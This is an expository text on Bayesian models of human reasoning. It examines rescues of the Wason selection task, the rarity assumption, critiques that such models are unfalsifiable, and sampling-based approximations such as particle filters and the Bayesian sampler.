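Another good test of an altered prior is to remove the evidence altogether. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told people that a group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or the reverse, and asked how likely it was that a member picked at random was an engineer. People who received no description of the person answered with the stated proportion. Those who received a description with no useful information said about 50%, whichever group they had heard about. A prior of one half would fit the 50% answers but not the answers given without a description. To keep that prior, a Bayesian would have to add that a useless description changes people's priors, which comes close to restating the anomaly.

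### Four cards

The most thorough rescue of this kind concerns the selection task, which Peter Wason devised in 1966. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 2 and 7, and they know that every letter has a number on its back and every number has a letter. They must decide which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

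Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so the logical choice is to turn over the E, which might have an odd number on its back, and the 7, which might have a vowel. Nothing behind the K or the 2 can break the rule. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) reports figures from an early study in which only 4% of people chose E and 7, while 46% chose E and 2 and 33% chose E alone. Wason concluded that people look for cases that agree with a rule and neglect those that could refute it.

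Oaksford and Chater replied that Wason had compared people with the wrong ideal. In their account, participants act like a scientist choosing an experiment. They treat the four cards as a sample from a larger pack and want to know which of two hypotheses is true of that pack: that vowels go with even numbers, or that letters and numbers are unrelated. The best card to turn is the one that can be expected to remove the most uncertainty. They measure uncertainty in bits, using Claude Shannon's formula:

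uncertainty = −Σ P(hypothesis) × log₂ P(hypothesis)

It equals 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected information gain of a card is the uncertainty before turning it, minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

expected gain = uncertainty now − Σ P(outcome) × (uncertainty after that outcome)

The expected gain from turning the E card can be calculated by assuming that the two hypotheses start out equally likely, that 22% of the cards in the pack have vowels and 27% have even numbers, and that the rule, if true, allows exceptions for 10% of vowels. The back of the E is then even with probability 0.9 if the rule holds and 0.27 if letters and numbers are unrelated. An even number would raise the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.77, leaving 0.78 bits of uncertainty, and an odd number would lower it to 0.12, leaving 0.53 bits. The probability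 of an even number is 58.5%, so turning the card would reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to an average of 0.68, an expected gain of 0.32 bits.

The same calculation for the other cards gives the third column of the table below. The second column is the share of people who chose each card, averaged over 34 experiments that Oaksford and Chater collected, with 845 participants in total.

| Card | Share who chose it | Gain in bits if 22% are vowels and 27% even | Gain in bits if 20% are vowels and 50% even |
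|---|---|---|---|
| E | 89% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| K | 16% | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With the first set of probabilities, the cards come out in the order people prefer: E, 2, 7, K. This is because vowels and even numbers are both uncommon in the imagined pack, which Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption. In their example, to find out whether eating tripe makes people ill, it makes sense to ask ill people whether they have eaten it. Asking healthy people is mostly a waste of time, since hardly anyone eats tripe and nearly all of them will say no whether or not the hypothesis is true.

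The last column uses figures closer to those for real letters and digits, since five of the 26 letters are vowels and half of all numbers are even. With these figures, the 7 is about twice as informative as the 2, and the best two cards are the logically correct ones. The rescue therefore works only if people treat even numbers as rare, although nearly everyone knows they are not.

### Where the rarity comes from

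Oaksford and Chater estimated the figures 0.22 and 0.27 from the same choices that the figures help to explain. Nine years after the original paper, in *Optimal data selection*, they found the two probabilities that made the model best fit the results of each of the 34 experiments, then averaged these values across experiments. Crupi and Calzavarini (2023), in *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science*, therefore see the selection task as a model case of how rational analysis proceeds. In their view, the findings lead the theorist to the rarity assumption, and the resulting model then accommodates the findings, which is weaker support than predicting them.

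They accept rational analysis as a way of building models. They object when two models fit equally well and a theorist prefers the Bayesian one because it portrays people as rational. The theorist is then using a claim about how people ought to reason as evidence of how they do reason.

Still, the fitted values are not arbitrary. Oaksford and Chater argue that everyday words name narrow categories, so that few things are tables or gorillas, and that people rely on this experience because the experimenter seldom says what pack the cards come from. Anderson's model of how people judge causes had used similar values, 0.25 for a cause and 0.27 for an effect. In *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy*, Navarro and Perfors show more generally that checking positive cases is close to optimal whenever hypotheses pick out fewer than half of the things in question.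 They also show that a preference for such narrow hypotheses follows if good categories group similar things together. If they are right, people have good reason to expect rarity in general, though it is less clear whether they should expect it of even numbers.

The model also could have failed. Its two adjustable probabilities give it a lot of freedom to fit the four data points in each experiment, but Oaksford and Chater note that it cannot fit a result in which everyone turns over every card. The main rival theories, in which people reason with logical rules or with mental pictures of the possibilities, would fit that result perfectly. On the actual data, the rivals did slightly worse than the model with the same number of adjustable values, and even that required a concession, because they predict that everyone picks the E and about one person in nine does not.

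Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis of the selection task agrees with logic. This could happen, for example, if the question is taken literally, as being about the four cards on the table. If the backs of those cards are otherwise independent, whatever is behind the 2 has no bearing on whether the rule is true of them, and an ideal Bayesian would turn over E and 7. Oaksford and Chater rejected Laming's analysis in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) and defended their own assumptions as psychologically sensible. Both sides used Bayes' rule but disagreed about whether most participants get the task right. Bayes' rule could not settle that, because the answer depended on what participants took the question to be.

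Other critics make the related point that people who answer a question about an imaginary pack, when the experimenter asked about four cards, have still made a mistake in understanding the question. Tenenbaum and Griffiths offered a similar reinterpretation of a mistake about coins. People think the sequence THTHTHHT more likely than eight tails in a row, although a fair coin produces each with probability 1/256. Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed that people are judging how strongly each sequence suggests that the coin is fair, and eight tails do suggest a biased coin. That is plausible for coins, because an everyday question about a run of tails usually is a question about the coin. The proposal still needs its own evidence, such as a change in people's answers when the experimenter makes the intended question clearer.

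### Tests of rarity

The rarity assumption has an important advantage over an unspecified prior because experimenters can try to change it. If people choose the 2 because they think even numbers are rare, they should choose it less often, and the 7 more often, when they learn that even numbers are common.

Oaksford, Chater and two colleagues confirmed this in 1997 with a simplified task that offered only the equivalents of the 2 and the 7, in stacks whose sizes showed how common each was. As the consequent of the rule (the "even number" part) became more common, people took fewer equivalents of the 2 and more of the 7. The effect survived when the experimenters dealt equal stacks from packs of different sizes, so people were not just picking from the smaller stack.

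The full four-card task proved harder. *Probabilistic Effects in Data Selection* (Oaksford, Chater and Grainger, 1999) reported four experiments, the first with 128 participants and rules about everyday matters such as politicians and private schools. The trends were in the predicted direction, but people never chose the equivalent of the 7 more often than that of the 2, even where the model said they should. The researchers suggested that their materials were too weak to overcome a default assumption of rarity. In the second experiment, two of the conditions came out in reverse order. The researchers suggested that people may have tested an absurd rule, such as "if an MP is a Conservative, they vote Labour", against its opposite and not against the hypothesis that the two are unrelated. The model fitted well when it included this alternative. Two further experiments with abstract materials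 gave results closer to the predictions.

Klaus Oberauer and two colleagues then reported three experiments and concluded that optimal data selection does not explain the task. The first experiment showed the predicted trends, but the other two showed no effect of probability. Oaksford and Chater replied that in those two experiments participants heard that the four cards came from a small random sample of a pack of 1,000. People might not have trusted the sample to resemble the pack, so they may have fallen back on assuming rarity in every condition.

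Without a test, this reply would look like a convenient excuse. If probabilities affect choices, the model is right, and if they do not, people have reverted to the default. Oaksford and Wakefield tested it using the same materials without the second sample. They showed participants 40 cards one at a time to let them experience the frequencies, and the predicted effects appeared. Afterwards they estimated each participant's probabilities by asking them to sort 50 imaginary cards into the four possible types. These estimates fitted the choices, but only after the researchers averaged them with the estimates from the condition in which both categories were rare, to allow for people's prior expectations.

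So there is quite good evidence that probabilities influence choices in this task, and a theory in which people only follow logical rules has trouble explaining this influence. The evidence for the particular values is weaker. When Oaksford and Chater fitted the model to experiments that told people the probabilities, the best-fitting values were higher than the stated probabilities when those were low, and lower when they were high. They point out that people distort probabilities in this way elsewhere too, but the stated numbers still do not determine the model's inputs.

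The rule that turns information gain into choice has also changed. In the original scheme, how often people chose a card depended on its share of the total information gain from all four. David Hardman tested this by replacing cards. If E, K, 2 and 7 have gains of 0.45, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.15 bits, and an experimenter lays out three K cards and one 7, each K's share rises from 5% to 17%. People should then choose K considerably more often, but in Hardman's experiments they did not. Oaksford and Chater responded with a new rule, borrowed from models of animals choosing where to feed, in which people go down the cards from best to worst and stop when the next is less than half as informative as the last. Under this rule, people stop at the 7 and ignore all three Ks. The new rule may well be right, but Oaksford and Chater introduced it after the result, and it changes a part of the model that has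 nothing to do with Bayes' rule.

Changing the goal attributed to people did at least produce a testable prediction. Several theorists proposed that participants care about the losses from accepting a false rule or rejecting a true one, and not only about information. In that case, people who disbelieve a rule should choose the 7 more than the 2. In an experiment by Green and Over, 55.3% chose the equivalent of the 7 when they believed the rule and 54.9% when they did not. Losses may still matter where an experiment makes them clear, such as when the rule concerns a dangerous disease, but they do not seem to explain choices in the plain version.

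### What a prior can and cannot imitate

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald answered a version of the question of how much a modeller could achieve by changing the prior alone. With the likelihood and the loss function fixed, a strategy is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Wald's complete class theorem states that every admissible strategy is the ideal Bayesian response for some prior if there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and strategies may include random choices. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible strategies are only limits of sequences of Bayesian ones.

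The theorem covers only admissible behaviour, though it is sometimes cited as if it made all behaviour Bayesian. Posterior matching, the habit of giving answers in proportion to their probabilities, can be inadmissible. In the weather example, the chance of rain is two thirds on a cloudy morning and about 4% on a clear one. A forecaster who matches these probabilities predicts rain on two thirds of cloudy mornings and 4% of clear ones, missing 40% of rainy days and giving a false alarm on 13% of sunny ones. A forecaster who predicts rain on 88% of cloudy mornings and never on clear ones gives just as many false alarms but misses only 21% of rainy days. Posterior matching is therefore inadmissible here, and no prior makes it ideal. To account for it, a Bayesian has to change the loss function or the likelihood, or propose that people sample their answers, which moves the explanation to the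 algorithmic level.

A modeller who can choose both the prior and the loss function can fit much more behaviour. In the earlier example, getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, and the person starts with odds of rain of 1 to 3. Whatever the sky looks like, they will act exactly like someone who thinks both mistakes equally bad and starts with odds of 5 to 3, because the prior odds and the ratio of the losses affect the decision only through their product. No amount of data on their umbrella habits could tell the two people apart. If the modeller can choose everything, the proof sketched in *Is everyone Bayes?* applies, and every behaviour fits some Bayesian model.

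Imitation of this kind can be informative. Psychologists often present heuristics, or simple rules of thumb, as alternatives to Bayesian reasoning. To judge which of two cities is larger, tallying counts the cues in favour of each, such as having a university or a football team, and gives every cue equal weight. Take-the-best uses only the single best cue that distinguishes the cities. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that both heuristics are equivalent to Bayesian inference in the limit of infinitely strong priors. With a weak prior, their model learns a separate weight for each cue from the data, as ordinary regression does. As the prior grows stronger, the data matter less, and at the extreme the model behaves like the heuristic. In their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength always performed best.

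Given this result, evidence that someone uses tallying does not by itself favour heuristics over Bayes, because it also supports a Bayesian model with an infinitely strong prior. But no evidence can change such a prior, so a modeller who ascribes it to people must predict that they will keep tallying however often they see that one cue is better than the rest. If they start weighting cues after enough feedback, the extreme prior was wrong.

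### The charge of flexibility

Bowers and Davis (2012) make this criticism general in *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience*, arguing that modellers can change priors, likelihoods and utility functions (loss functions with the sign reversed) in so many arbitrary ways that their models are unfalsifiable.

Griffiths and colleagues accept that Bayesian models contain many free choices but deny that they contain more than other models do. Modellers who build neural networks choose the architecture, the learning algorithm, the starting state and the training examples, and those who write theories as if-then rules can add as many rules as they like. Griffiths and colleagues think the choices in a Bayesian model attract more criticism because the modeller has to state them, whereas a prior built into a network's learning algorithm can go unnoticed.

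This is a fair defence of the Bayesian approach against its competitors, but it does little for a particular model, which is no better supported because a rival could also have been adjusted to fit the data. The problem is better measured by how many possible results a model's free choices would let it fit than by the number of those choices. On that measure the account of the selection task does fairly well, since it cannot accommodate people who turn over every card. A Bayesian account of a single answer to the cab problem does as badly as possible, since it could be adjusted to fit any answer.

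Two other critics identified freedoms modelers have that readers tend to overlook, the first of which is the choice of task. Peter Battaglia and two colleagues asked people whether towers of blocks on a screen would fall. A model that combined Newton's physics with some error in perceiving the blocks' positions closely predicted their answers. The critics then applied the same model to a task with the same physics, a balance beam with weights at different distances from the middle, and it predicted that people would almost always be right. But children and many untrained adults make systematic errors on this task, such as counting the weights and ignoring the distances. If researchers mostly publish on tasks like the towers, the record will make people look closer to the ideal than they are.

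Modellers can also choose the rule that turns beliefs into responses. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman showed people three objects and asked which word they would use to pick out one of them. In one set, "blue" applied to two of the objects and "circle" only to the intended one. Their model assumed that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are, so it predicted "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. Participants divided $100 between the words to show how likely they were to use each, and they put 67% on "circle", almost exactly as predicted. But in standard decision theory an ideal agent always takes the best option, so an ideal speaker would say "circle" 100% of the time. Critics suspect that nearly everybody would do so in ordinary conversation, and that participants split the money because the instructions told them to divide it.

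Goodman, Frank, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) answered in *Relevant and Robust* that such criticisms of individual models, though worth considering, reveal no systematic fault in the probabilistic approach. As Griffiths and colleagues had already noted, the proportional rule comes from a long tradition in the study of choice and is not specifically Bayesian. That makes it better than a rule invented for the occasion. But it only describes how people respond, so the fit of a model that includes it is no longer evidence that people are optimal. The same critics found modellers using the proportional rule in one study, the most probable answer in another and the middle of the posterior in a third.

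### Measuring the prior

The best answer to the charge that Bayesian models are too flexible is to estimate the prior independently of the responses the model has to explain. The standard example is Griffiths and Tenenbaum's (2006) study of everyday predictions, which took its priors from real records. Participants heard what a film had earned so far, or which line of a poem was a friend's favourite, and predicted the film's final earnings or the poem's length. The model matched their answers on seven of nine questions.

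Even here, Griffiths and Tenenbaum needed a likelihood as well as a prior to compute a posterior. The likelihood is the chance of hearing a particular figure about a film with a given final total. They assumed that people are equally likely to hear about a film at any point on its way to that total. The critics of Frank and Goodman's study objected that films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight*, which took $533 million in all, had $158 million after three days, so hardly anyone can have heard that it had taken $10 million. A more realistic likelihood lowers the ideal predictions, so people's answers, which had looked optimal, turn out too high. Favourite lines of poetry are not spread evenly through a poem either. In an online collection, they were usually the first or last line, and the last was chosen about twice as often as the first.

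These corrections change the verdict on optimality, but the original model may still describe how people reason, because measured frequencies show only what people ought to believe. People might share Griffiths and Tenenbaum's assumption that any moment is as likely as another. They would then be reasoning as the model describes, but would be mistaken about films.

Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish tried to measure people's priors in 2009. In their method, iterated learning, one person's answer becomes the information given to the next. If every participant applies Bayes' rule with the same prior and samples an answer from the posterior, the influence of the original information gradually disappears and the distribution of answers converges on the shared prior. This avoids fitting the prior to the task that the model must explain. But the method assumes that people use Bayes'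 rule, so it can supply a prior for a Bayesian model but cannot by itself show that the model is right.

Researchers could treat the cab problem in a similar way. Before people hear from any witness, researchers could ask some of them how likely it is that the cab was Blue and others how often such a witness would be right. Either rescue would then have to use the numbers people had given. If they said 15% and 80% but still put the probability that the cab was Blue at 0.80 after hearing the witness, both rescues would fail.

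### Bayesian models without optimality

Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers (2017) propose a more radical way out in *Bayesian models of cognition revisited*. They distinguish two uses of a Bayesian model. The first treats the model as a standard of good reasoning and takes a match with behaviour as evidence that people meet it. The second, which they call descriptive, uses the model to state a psychological theory precisely: people have these beliefs and combine them with evidence in this way. A descriptive modeller can openly estimate the prior from people's responses, because the prior is now a finding about what people believe, with no claim that the beliefs are correct or the reasoning optimal. Tauber and colleagues work through three cases in which the two uses lead to different models and conclusions, and they blame much of the confusion in the debate on researchers who slide from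 one use to the other.

This descriptive approach removes what was objectionable about many of the rescues above. Modellers can reasonably estimate that participants in the selection task act as if 27% of numbers were even, as long as they don't conclude that the participants are rational because the estimate makes the model fit. But a prior estimated from behaviour cannot explain why that behaviour suits the world, which is the "why" in Marr's top level. A descriptive modeller who wants such an explanation must show separately that the prior is a good one to have.

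Descriptive models can still be wrong. Suppose a researcher estimates from the original cab problem that people start with even odds, and the same people then answer 0.31 when the witness is 60% reliable. The researcher can estimate a new prior for the new witness, but it would no longer be an estimate of a prior, because what people believe before they hear any evidence should not depend on how reliable the witness is.

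## Adding an algorithm that only approximates the ideal

A defender can keep the ideal unchanged and describe how people try to reach it. In the most popular version of this defence, exact Bayesian inference is too hard for anyone to carry out, so people use a shortcut that comes close, and the anomalies are side effects of the shortcut. Each shortcut produces its own errors, which a modeller can calculate and compare with the errors people make.

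### Too many hypotheses

Bayes' rule is easy to apply to two hypotheses, such as rain and sun, but hard when each hypothesis combines many smaller ones. Suppose a learner wants to work out which objects in a collection belong together. There are two ways to group two objects and five ways to group three, but 115,975 ways to group ten (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010, *Rational approximations to rational models*). An exact reasoner has to score every grouping, and start again whenever a new object turns up. There are also more than three million possible causal structures for six variables (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014, *One and Done?*). Problems like these are intractable, meaning that the work needed for an exact answer grows so fast with the size of the problem that only small cases are feasible.

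Statisticians and engineers face the same difficulty and usually settle for approximate answers. Sanborn and colleagues proposed that psychologists borrow the statisticians' algorithms and test them as theories of what people do. The modeller starts with the ideal, looks for efficient ways to approximate it, and checks which approximation makes the same mistakes people do.

Many of these algorithms rely on sampling. They draw hypotheses at random, with more probable ones drawn more often, and use the sample to approximate the whole distribution. For example, to estimate the chance that a pile of plates will topple, someone could imagine the scene ten times, slightly differently each time, and count how often the pile falls. With more draws, the estimate tends to get closer to the exact probability.

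### Answering from a few draws

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the posterior probability of A is 0.7. An ideal reasoner who wants to be right as often as possible always answers A. A person who samples takes a few independent draws from the posterior, each with a 70% chance of being A, and gives the most common answer. With three draws, the majority is A if all three are A, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. This person therefore answers A about 78% of the time.

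| Number of draws | How often the person answers A | How often the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| Ideal reasoner | 100% | 70% |

Someone who answers from a single sample of the posterior gives each answer as often as it is probable, which is called posterior matching. Larger samples explain why some people fall between matching and the ideal of always choosing the most probable answer.

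The account also rules out a preference for B. If people draw fairly from the posterior and go with the majority, they will answer A at least 70% of the time, however many draws they take. Fair sampling therefore cannot explain people's usual answer of 0.80 to the cab problem. The posterior probability that the cab was Blue is 0.41, so a person who used one draw would say "Blue" 41% of the time, and a person who used three would say it 37% of the time. To attribute the usual answer to sampling, a defender needs a sampler biased towards Blue and an independent reason to expect that bias.

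Some evidence suggests that individuals use very few draws. Vul and colleagues describe a reanalysis, led by Noah Goodman, of data from more than 100 people who learned to sort items into two categories and then classified seven test items. An ideal learner would average over all the possible sorting rules, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This average almost perfectly matched the share of people who put each item in a given category, but it poorly predicted individuals' patterns of answers across the seven items. Each person seemed to have picked one or a few rules and applied them throughout, with more people picking the more probable rules.

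In Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study of everyday predictions, the median answer to each question was close to the ideal, and the spread of answers resembled the spread of the posterior. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that the match with Bayes reflected averages over many individuals. They found that two samples per person could account for the data, and argued that such a process is "qualitatively distinct" from Bayesian inference.

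Vul and colleagues reply that a few draws are enough for a good decision, even if they give a terrible estimate of the probability itself. Jacob Bernoulli in effect calculated that someone would need more than 25,000 observations to be practically certain of a probability to within 0.02. But to choose between two answers, a person only needs to know which is more probable. If every posterior between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely, as Vul and colleagues assume, an ideal reasoner is right 75% of the time, a person who uses one draw 67%, and a person who guesses 50%. One draw gives two thirds of the improvement over guessing that exact inference would. The loss relative to exact inference is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the posterior is 0.75. They also argue that, if draws take time, stopping after one can be the best policy over many decisions.

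If people sample, they should draw more samples when more depends on the answer. Vul and colleagues looked at 25 published experiments in which people predicted outcomes and tended to match probabilities. They estimated the number of samples from how far people went beyond matching, and found that it was higher in experiments where a better strategy would have earned more money (a correlation of 0.61). Defenders of the Bayesian ideal need evidence like this, that errors shrink when accuracy matters more. But it is fairly weak, because any theory on which people try harder for more money predicts the same correlation, and the experiments also differed in more than their stakes. A better experiment would vary the stakes for the same people and check whether the rate at which they choose the likelier outcome rises in the steps that sampling predicts, from 70% to 78% to 84%.

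### Particle filters and order effects

To take a majority vote among draws, a person must be able to draw from the posterior. A particle filter produces such draws when data arrive one at a time. It keeps a number of complete guesses, called particles, and updates them as the data come in. Sanborn and colleagues applied it to John Anderson's rational model of categorisation, in which a learner groups similar objects into clusters and uses the clusters to predict the properties of new objects. Each particle is one way of grouping the objects seen so far.

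1. Start every particle with the first object in a cluster of its own.
2. When another object arrives, list every way of adding it to each particle, either in an existing cluster or in a new one.
3. Give each option a weight, its prior times its likelihood.
4. Draw a new set of particles at random from all the options, in proportion to their weights.
5. Go back to step 2 for the next object. To answer a question at any point, average over the current particles.

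Anderson's prior favours large clusters. At a middle setting of the model's one prior parameter, the nth object joins a cluster with M members with probability M/n and starts a new cluster with probability 1/n. Suppose the first object is a large black circle and the second a large black square. The prior probability that they belong together is one half. If the learner starts with no expectations about the features, an object joining a one-member cluster has a two-thirds chance of sharing any particular feature with that member, while each feature of an object in a new cluster has a probability of one half. The square shares the circle's size and colour but not its shape, so its likelihood is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.148 if it joins the circle and 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125 if it does not. The posterior probability that they belong together is 0.148/(0.148 + 0.125), or 54%.

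With 100 particles, about 54 will put the two objects together and 46 will keep them apart. If later objects make more sense with the two kept apart, the particles that separate them will be copied more often in step 4, and the others will tend to disappear. With only one particle, the learner has a 54% chance of putting the objects together and can never reverse its decision.

Anderson had used a simpler shortcut to make his model usable. It permanently assigns each object to its most probable cluster, so the circle and the square would always end up together. This is a one-particle filter that takes the most probable cluster in step 4 instead of drawing one at random. Sanborn and colleagues show that both algorithms belong to a family in which the learner raises each probability to a power γ before drawing. With γ = 1 the draw follows the posterior, and as γ grows without limit the draw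 approaches Anderson's rule.

An experiment by Anderson and Michael Matessa distinguished between these versions. Forty people saw 16 objects in one of two orders, then sorted all 16 into two groups of eight. One order made the first two of the objects' four features stand out early on, and the other made the last two stand out. In Anderson's underlying model, order does not affect the posterior, so any effect of order counts against the exact ideal.

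| Learner | Sorted by a feature that stood out early |
|---|---|
| People | 62.5% |
| Anderson's shortcut | 100% |
| One random particle | 63% |
| 100 particles | 52% |

The match between people and a single random particle is striking, but with 40 participants the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The result rules out Anderson's shortcut but barely distinguishes one particle from a hundred. Sanborn and colleagues also report that 100 particles with γ = 2 produce roughly the same order effect as one particle with γ = 1, and they acknowledge that their simulations provide little evidence about how many particles people use.

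Better evidence comes from experiments with misleading objects, each of which looks like a member of the wrong category. People usually misclassify these objects at first and learn the right answer later, some sooner than others. Anderson's shortcut reproduces the average learning curve but not the individual ones, because its first placement of a misleading object almost entirely determines all later ones. A random particle sometimes puts the object in a new cluster of its own, and after that the learner classifies it correctly. The random particle fitted these data better at all 80 parameter settings the researchers tried.

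This comparison is evidence for one process over another, but it assumes the same ideal for both. On two older data sets about how people generalise from specific examples, Anderson's shortcut, one particle and 100 particles all fitted well, with correlations of at least 0.90, so the choice of algorithm made little difference to the fit. The order effects and the individual differences, however, depend almost entirely on the algorithm, since exact inference would produce neither.

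Giving each learner a single particle also explains how a group can look Bayesian when its members do not. Each learner ends up with one grouping, sometimes an odd one, but the average over many learners is close to the exact posterior. This average is slightly biased because a learner with one particle cannot correct early decisions.

### Linda and the Bayesian sampler

Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda as bright, outspoken and concerned about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. No change of prior can make the answer ideal, because under any prior, two things together are at most as probable as either one alone.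 A Bayesian has to say that people understood the question differently, or that their reasoning process only approximates the ideal.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) blame the process in *The Bayesian Sampler*. They assume that people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining cases, and ask how people should turn the count into a number. The obvious way is to report the proportion, but this gives absurd answers for small samples. Someone who has imagined one throw at a coconut, and hit it, would conclude that they can never miss. Zhu and colleagues propose that people temper the proportion with a general prior about probabilities:

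estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the number of draws, S is the number in which the event happens, and β sets the strength of the prior. With β = 1, which treats all probabilities as equally likely beforehand, the thrower estimates a two-thirds chance of hitting the coconut. If P is the probability from which the person is sampling, the estimate will on average be

average estimate = [N / (N + 2β)] × P + β / (N + 2β)

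which always lies between P and one half. People's estimates do avoid the extremes, and the formula gives sensible sizes for the effect. With β = 1, the ideal 97% after four red chips becomes an average of 83% for a person who uses five draws and 66% for a person who uses one, which is about the range of conservatism that Edwards estimated. However, if people start from even odds, pulling every estimate towards one half can only make them too cautious, so the sampler does not explain why they are too bold with weak evidence.

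To explain the conjunction fallacy, Zhu and colleagues add that people may draw fewer samples for a conjunction, because checking two things takes longer than checking one. For example, if Linda has a 5% probability of being a bank teller and a 4% probability of being a feminist bank teller, then with β = 1, ten draws give an average estimate of 12.5% for the bank teller. Four draws give an average of 19% for the feminist bank teller, so the less probable option looks more probable. If both probabilities are well above one half, the extra pull toward one half lowers the estimate for the conjunction, and if the two are far apart, the fallacy should be rare. Experimenters have found cases where people commit it less often than chance.

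Zhu and colleagues discuss two weaknesses of this explanation. The fallacy is more common when people choose between the options than when they estimate each probability. But someone comparing two options could use the same draws for both, and would then never commit the fallacy, because every imagined feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only their running totals and have to draw again for each option.

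The other weakness is that the sampler is not fully Bayesian. It uses the same prior for every kind of question, and these priors contradict one another. If a person thinks that all probabilities are equally likely for "feminist bank teller", and also for "bank teller who is not a feminist", they cannot consistently think so about "bank teller". A person with consistent priors would use a slightly different formula for each kind of question, but the formulas are no harder to calculate. With equal numbers of draws, the person's estimates would on average obey probability theory. Zhu and colleagues reply that real questions are often ambiguous, so a single formula may be simpler and more robust. Even so, the average errors depend on the inconsistent priors as well as on sampling, and a shortage of computing power does not explain the inconsistency.

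### Telling sampling from noise

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already explained many of the same errors without any prior. In their model, people count remembered cases but misread each one with a small probability d, so the average estimate is (1 − 2d) × P + d. This equals the Bayesian sampler's average whenever d = β/(N + 2β). For example, ten draws with β = 1 give the same average as misreading one case in twelve. Average estimates of a single event, a conjunction or a disjunction ("A or B") therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

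They differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is icy given that it is frosty. In the noise model, people count the days they remember as both icy and frosty and divide by the days they remember as frosty, with errors in both counts. In the Bayesian sampler, people think only of frosty days and treat the question like any other. To see how a test can exploit this, consider the sum

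P(icy | frosty) × P(frosty) + P(icy | not frosty) × P(not frosty) − P(icy)

The sum is zero in probability theory. It is also zero on average in the noise model, because the errors cancel, but they do not cancel in the sampler. If ice and frost always occurred together, on one day in ten, a sampler with ten draws and β = 1 would give an average sum of about 0.06. For closely linked events that are very common, the sum would be negative.

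Zhu and colleagues tested four sums of this kind by asking 59 people about English weather. For "icy" and "frosty", which are rare and closely linked, all four sums were above zero. For "normal" and "typical", which are common and closely linked, three of the four were below zero. The Bayesian sampler was the best fit for the average answers of 40 participants, and the noise model was the best fit for those of 18. In another experiment, 84 people judged more loosely linked pairs, such as "cold" and "rainy". The sums were close to zero, as both models predict, but the sampler was still the better fit for more people's averages, 52 against 32. The participants had also judged "warm" and "snowy", a strongly dependent pair, but Zhu and colleagues left those answers out of the analysis.

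The results were less clear when they fitted the individual answers instead of the averages. The sampler did better if people were assumed to use at most 17 draws. When larger samples were allowed, the models tied in the experiment on closely linked pairs, and the noise model did better in the other experiment.

The successful test supports a claim about how people handle conditional probabilities, but it does not show that a prior, rather than noisy memory, pulls the estimates towards one half. Zhu and colleagues note that a noise model could also assume that people think only of frosty days, and that it would then make the same average predictions as the sampler for every question.

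Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) have since extended the approach to choices, confidence and response times in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, where each draw depends on earlier ones. If such a sampler stops early, its answers stay close to its starting point. This helps to explain why people give different estimates for "death from natural causes" and "death from heart attack, cancer and other natural causes". Naming typical examples raises the estimate and naming unlikely ones lowers it, as if the wording sets the starting point. A defender who wanted to explain the cab problem by a sampler that starts from the witness's statement would need similar evidence that the error shifts when experimenters change the starting point.

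### Is matching rational?

Eberhardt and Danks (2011) argue in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences* that posterior matching, in which the share of people choosing each answer matches its probability, is a problem for Bayesians, although Bayesians often report it as a success. In one of their examples, children heard a story in which a deer got itchy spots every day after two possible causes, one of which was the same each day. The modellers worked out how probable each cause should be to an ideal child and compared these probabilities with the share of real children who chose each cause. But if all the children have the same beliefs and want to be right, they should all choose the most probable cause. If three answers have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, everyone should choose the third, so a 30-30-40 split is evidence against the ideal.

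They put the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. People learn and infer by Bayes' rule.
2. People choose the option that is best given their beliefs.
3. Experimenters succeed in giving participants the same priors and the same reasons to be right.
4. The distribution of answers across participants matches the posterior.

Eberhardt and Danks consider several ways to reconcile matching with rational choice. Matching can be sensible when people compete. If food is at one place with probability 0.75 and at another with probability 0.25, and two foragers who choose the same place both get nothing, each does well to match the probabilities. But the children answering about the deer weren't competing, since one child's correct answer didn't prevent another's. Alternatively, each person might choose the best option given their own values and beliefs, which differ slightly from other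 people's. The answers would then vary, but their distribution would equal the posterior only if the differences had exactly the right form, and nobody had measured them. People might also treat the experiment as a different, more familiar task, but then the modeller has to say which task and why.

They also find it odd that people should manage the hard part, updating their beliefs, and then fail at the easy part, picking the largest number. Sampling explains this well. A person who samples never sees the whole posterior, so they need many draws to find the most probable answer, and stopping after one produces matching. The sampling account therefore abandons claim 2 and explains why it fails.

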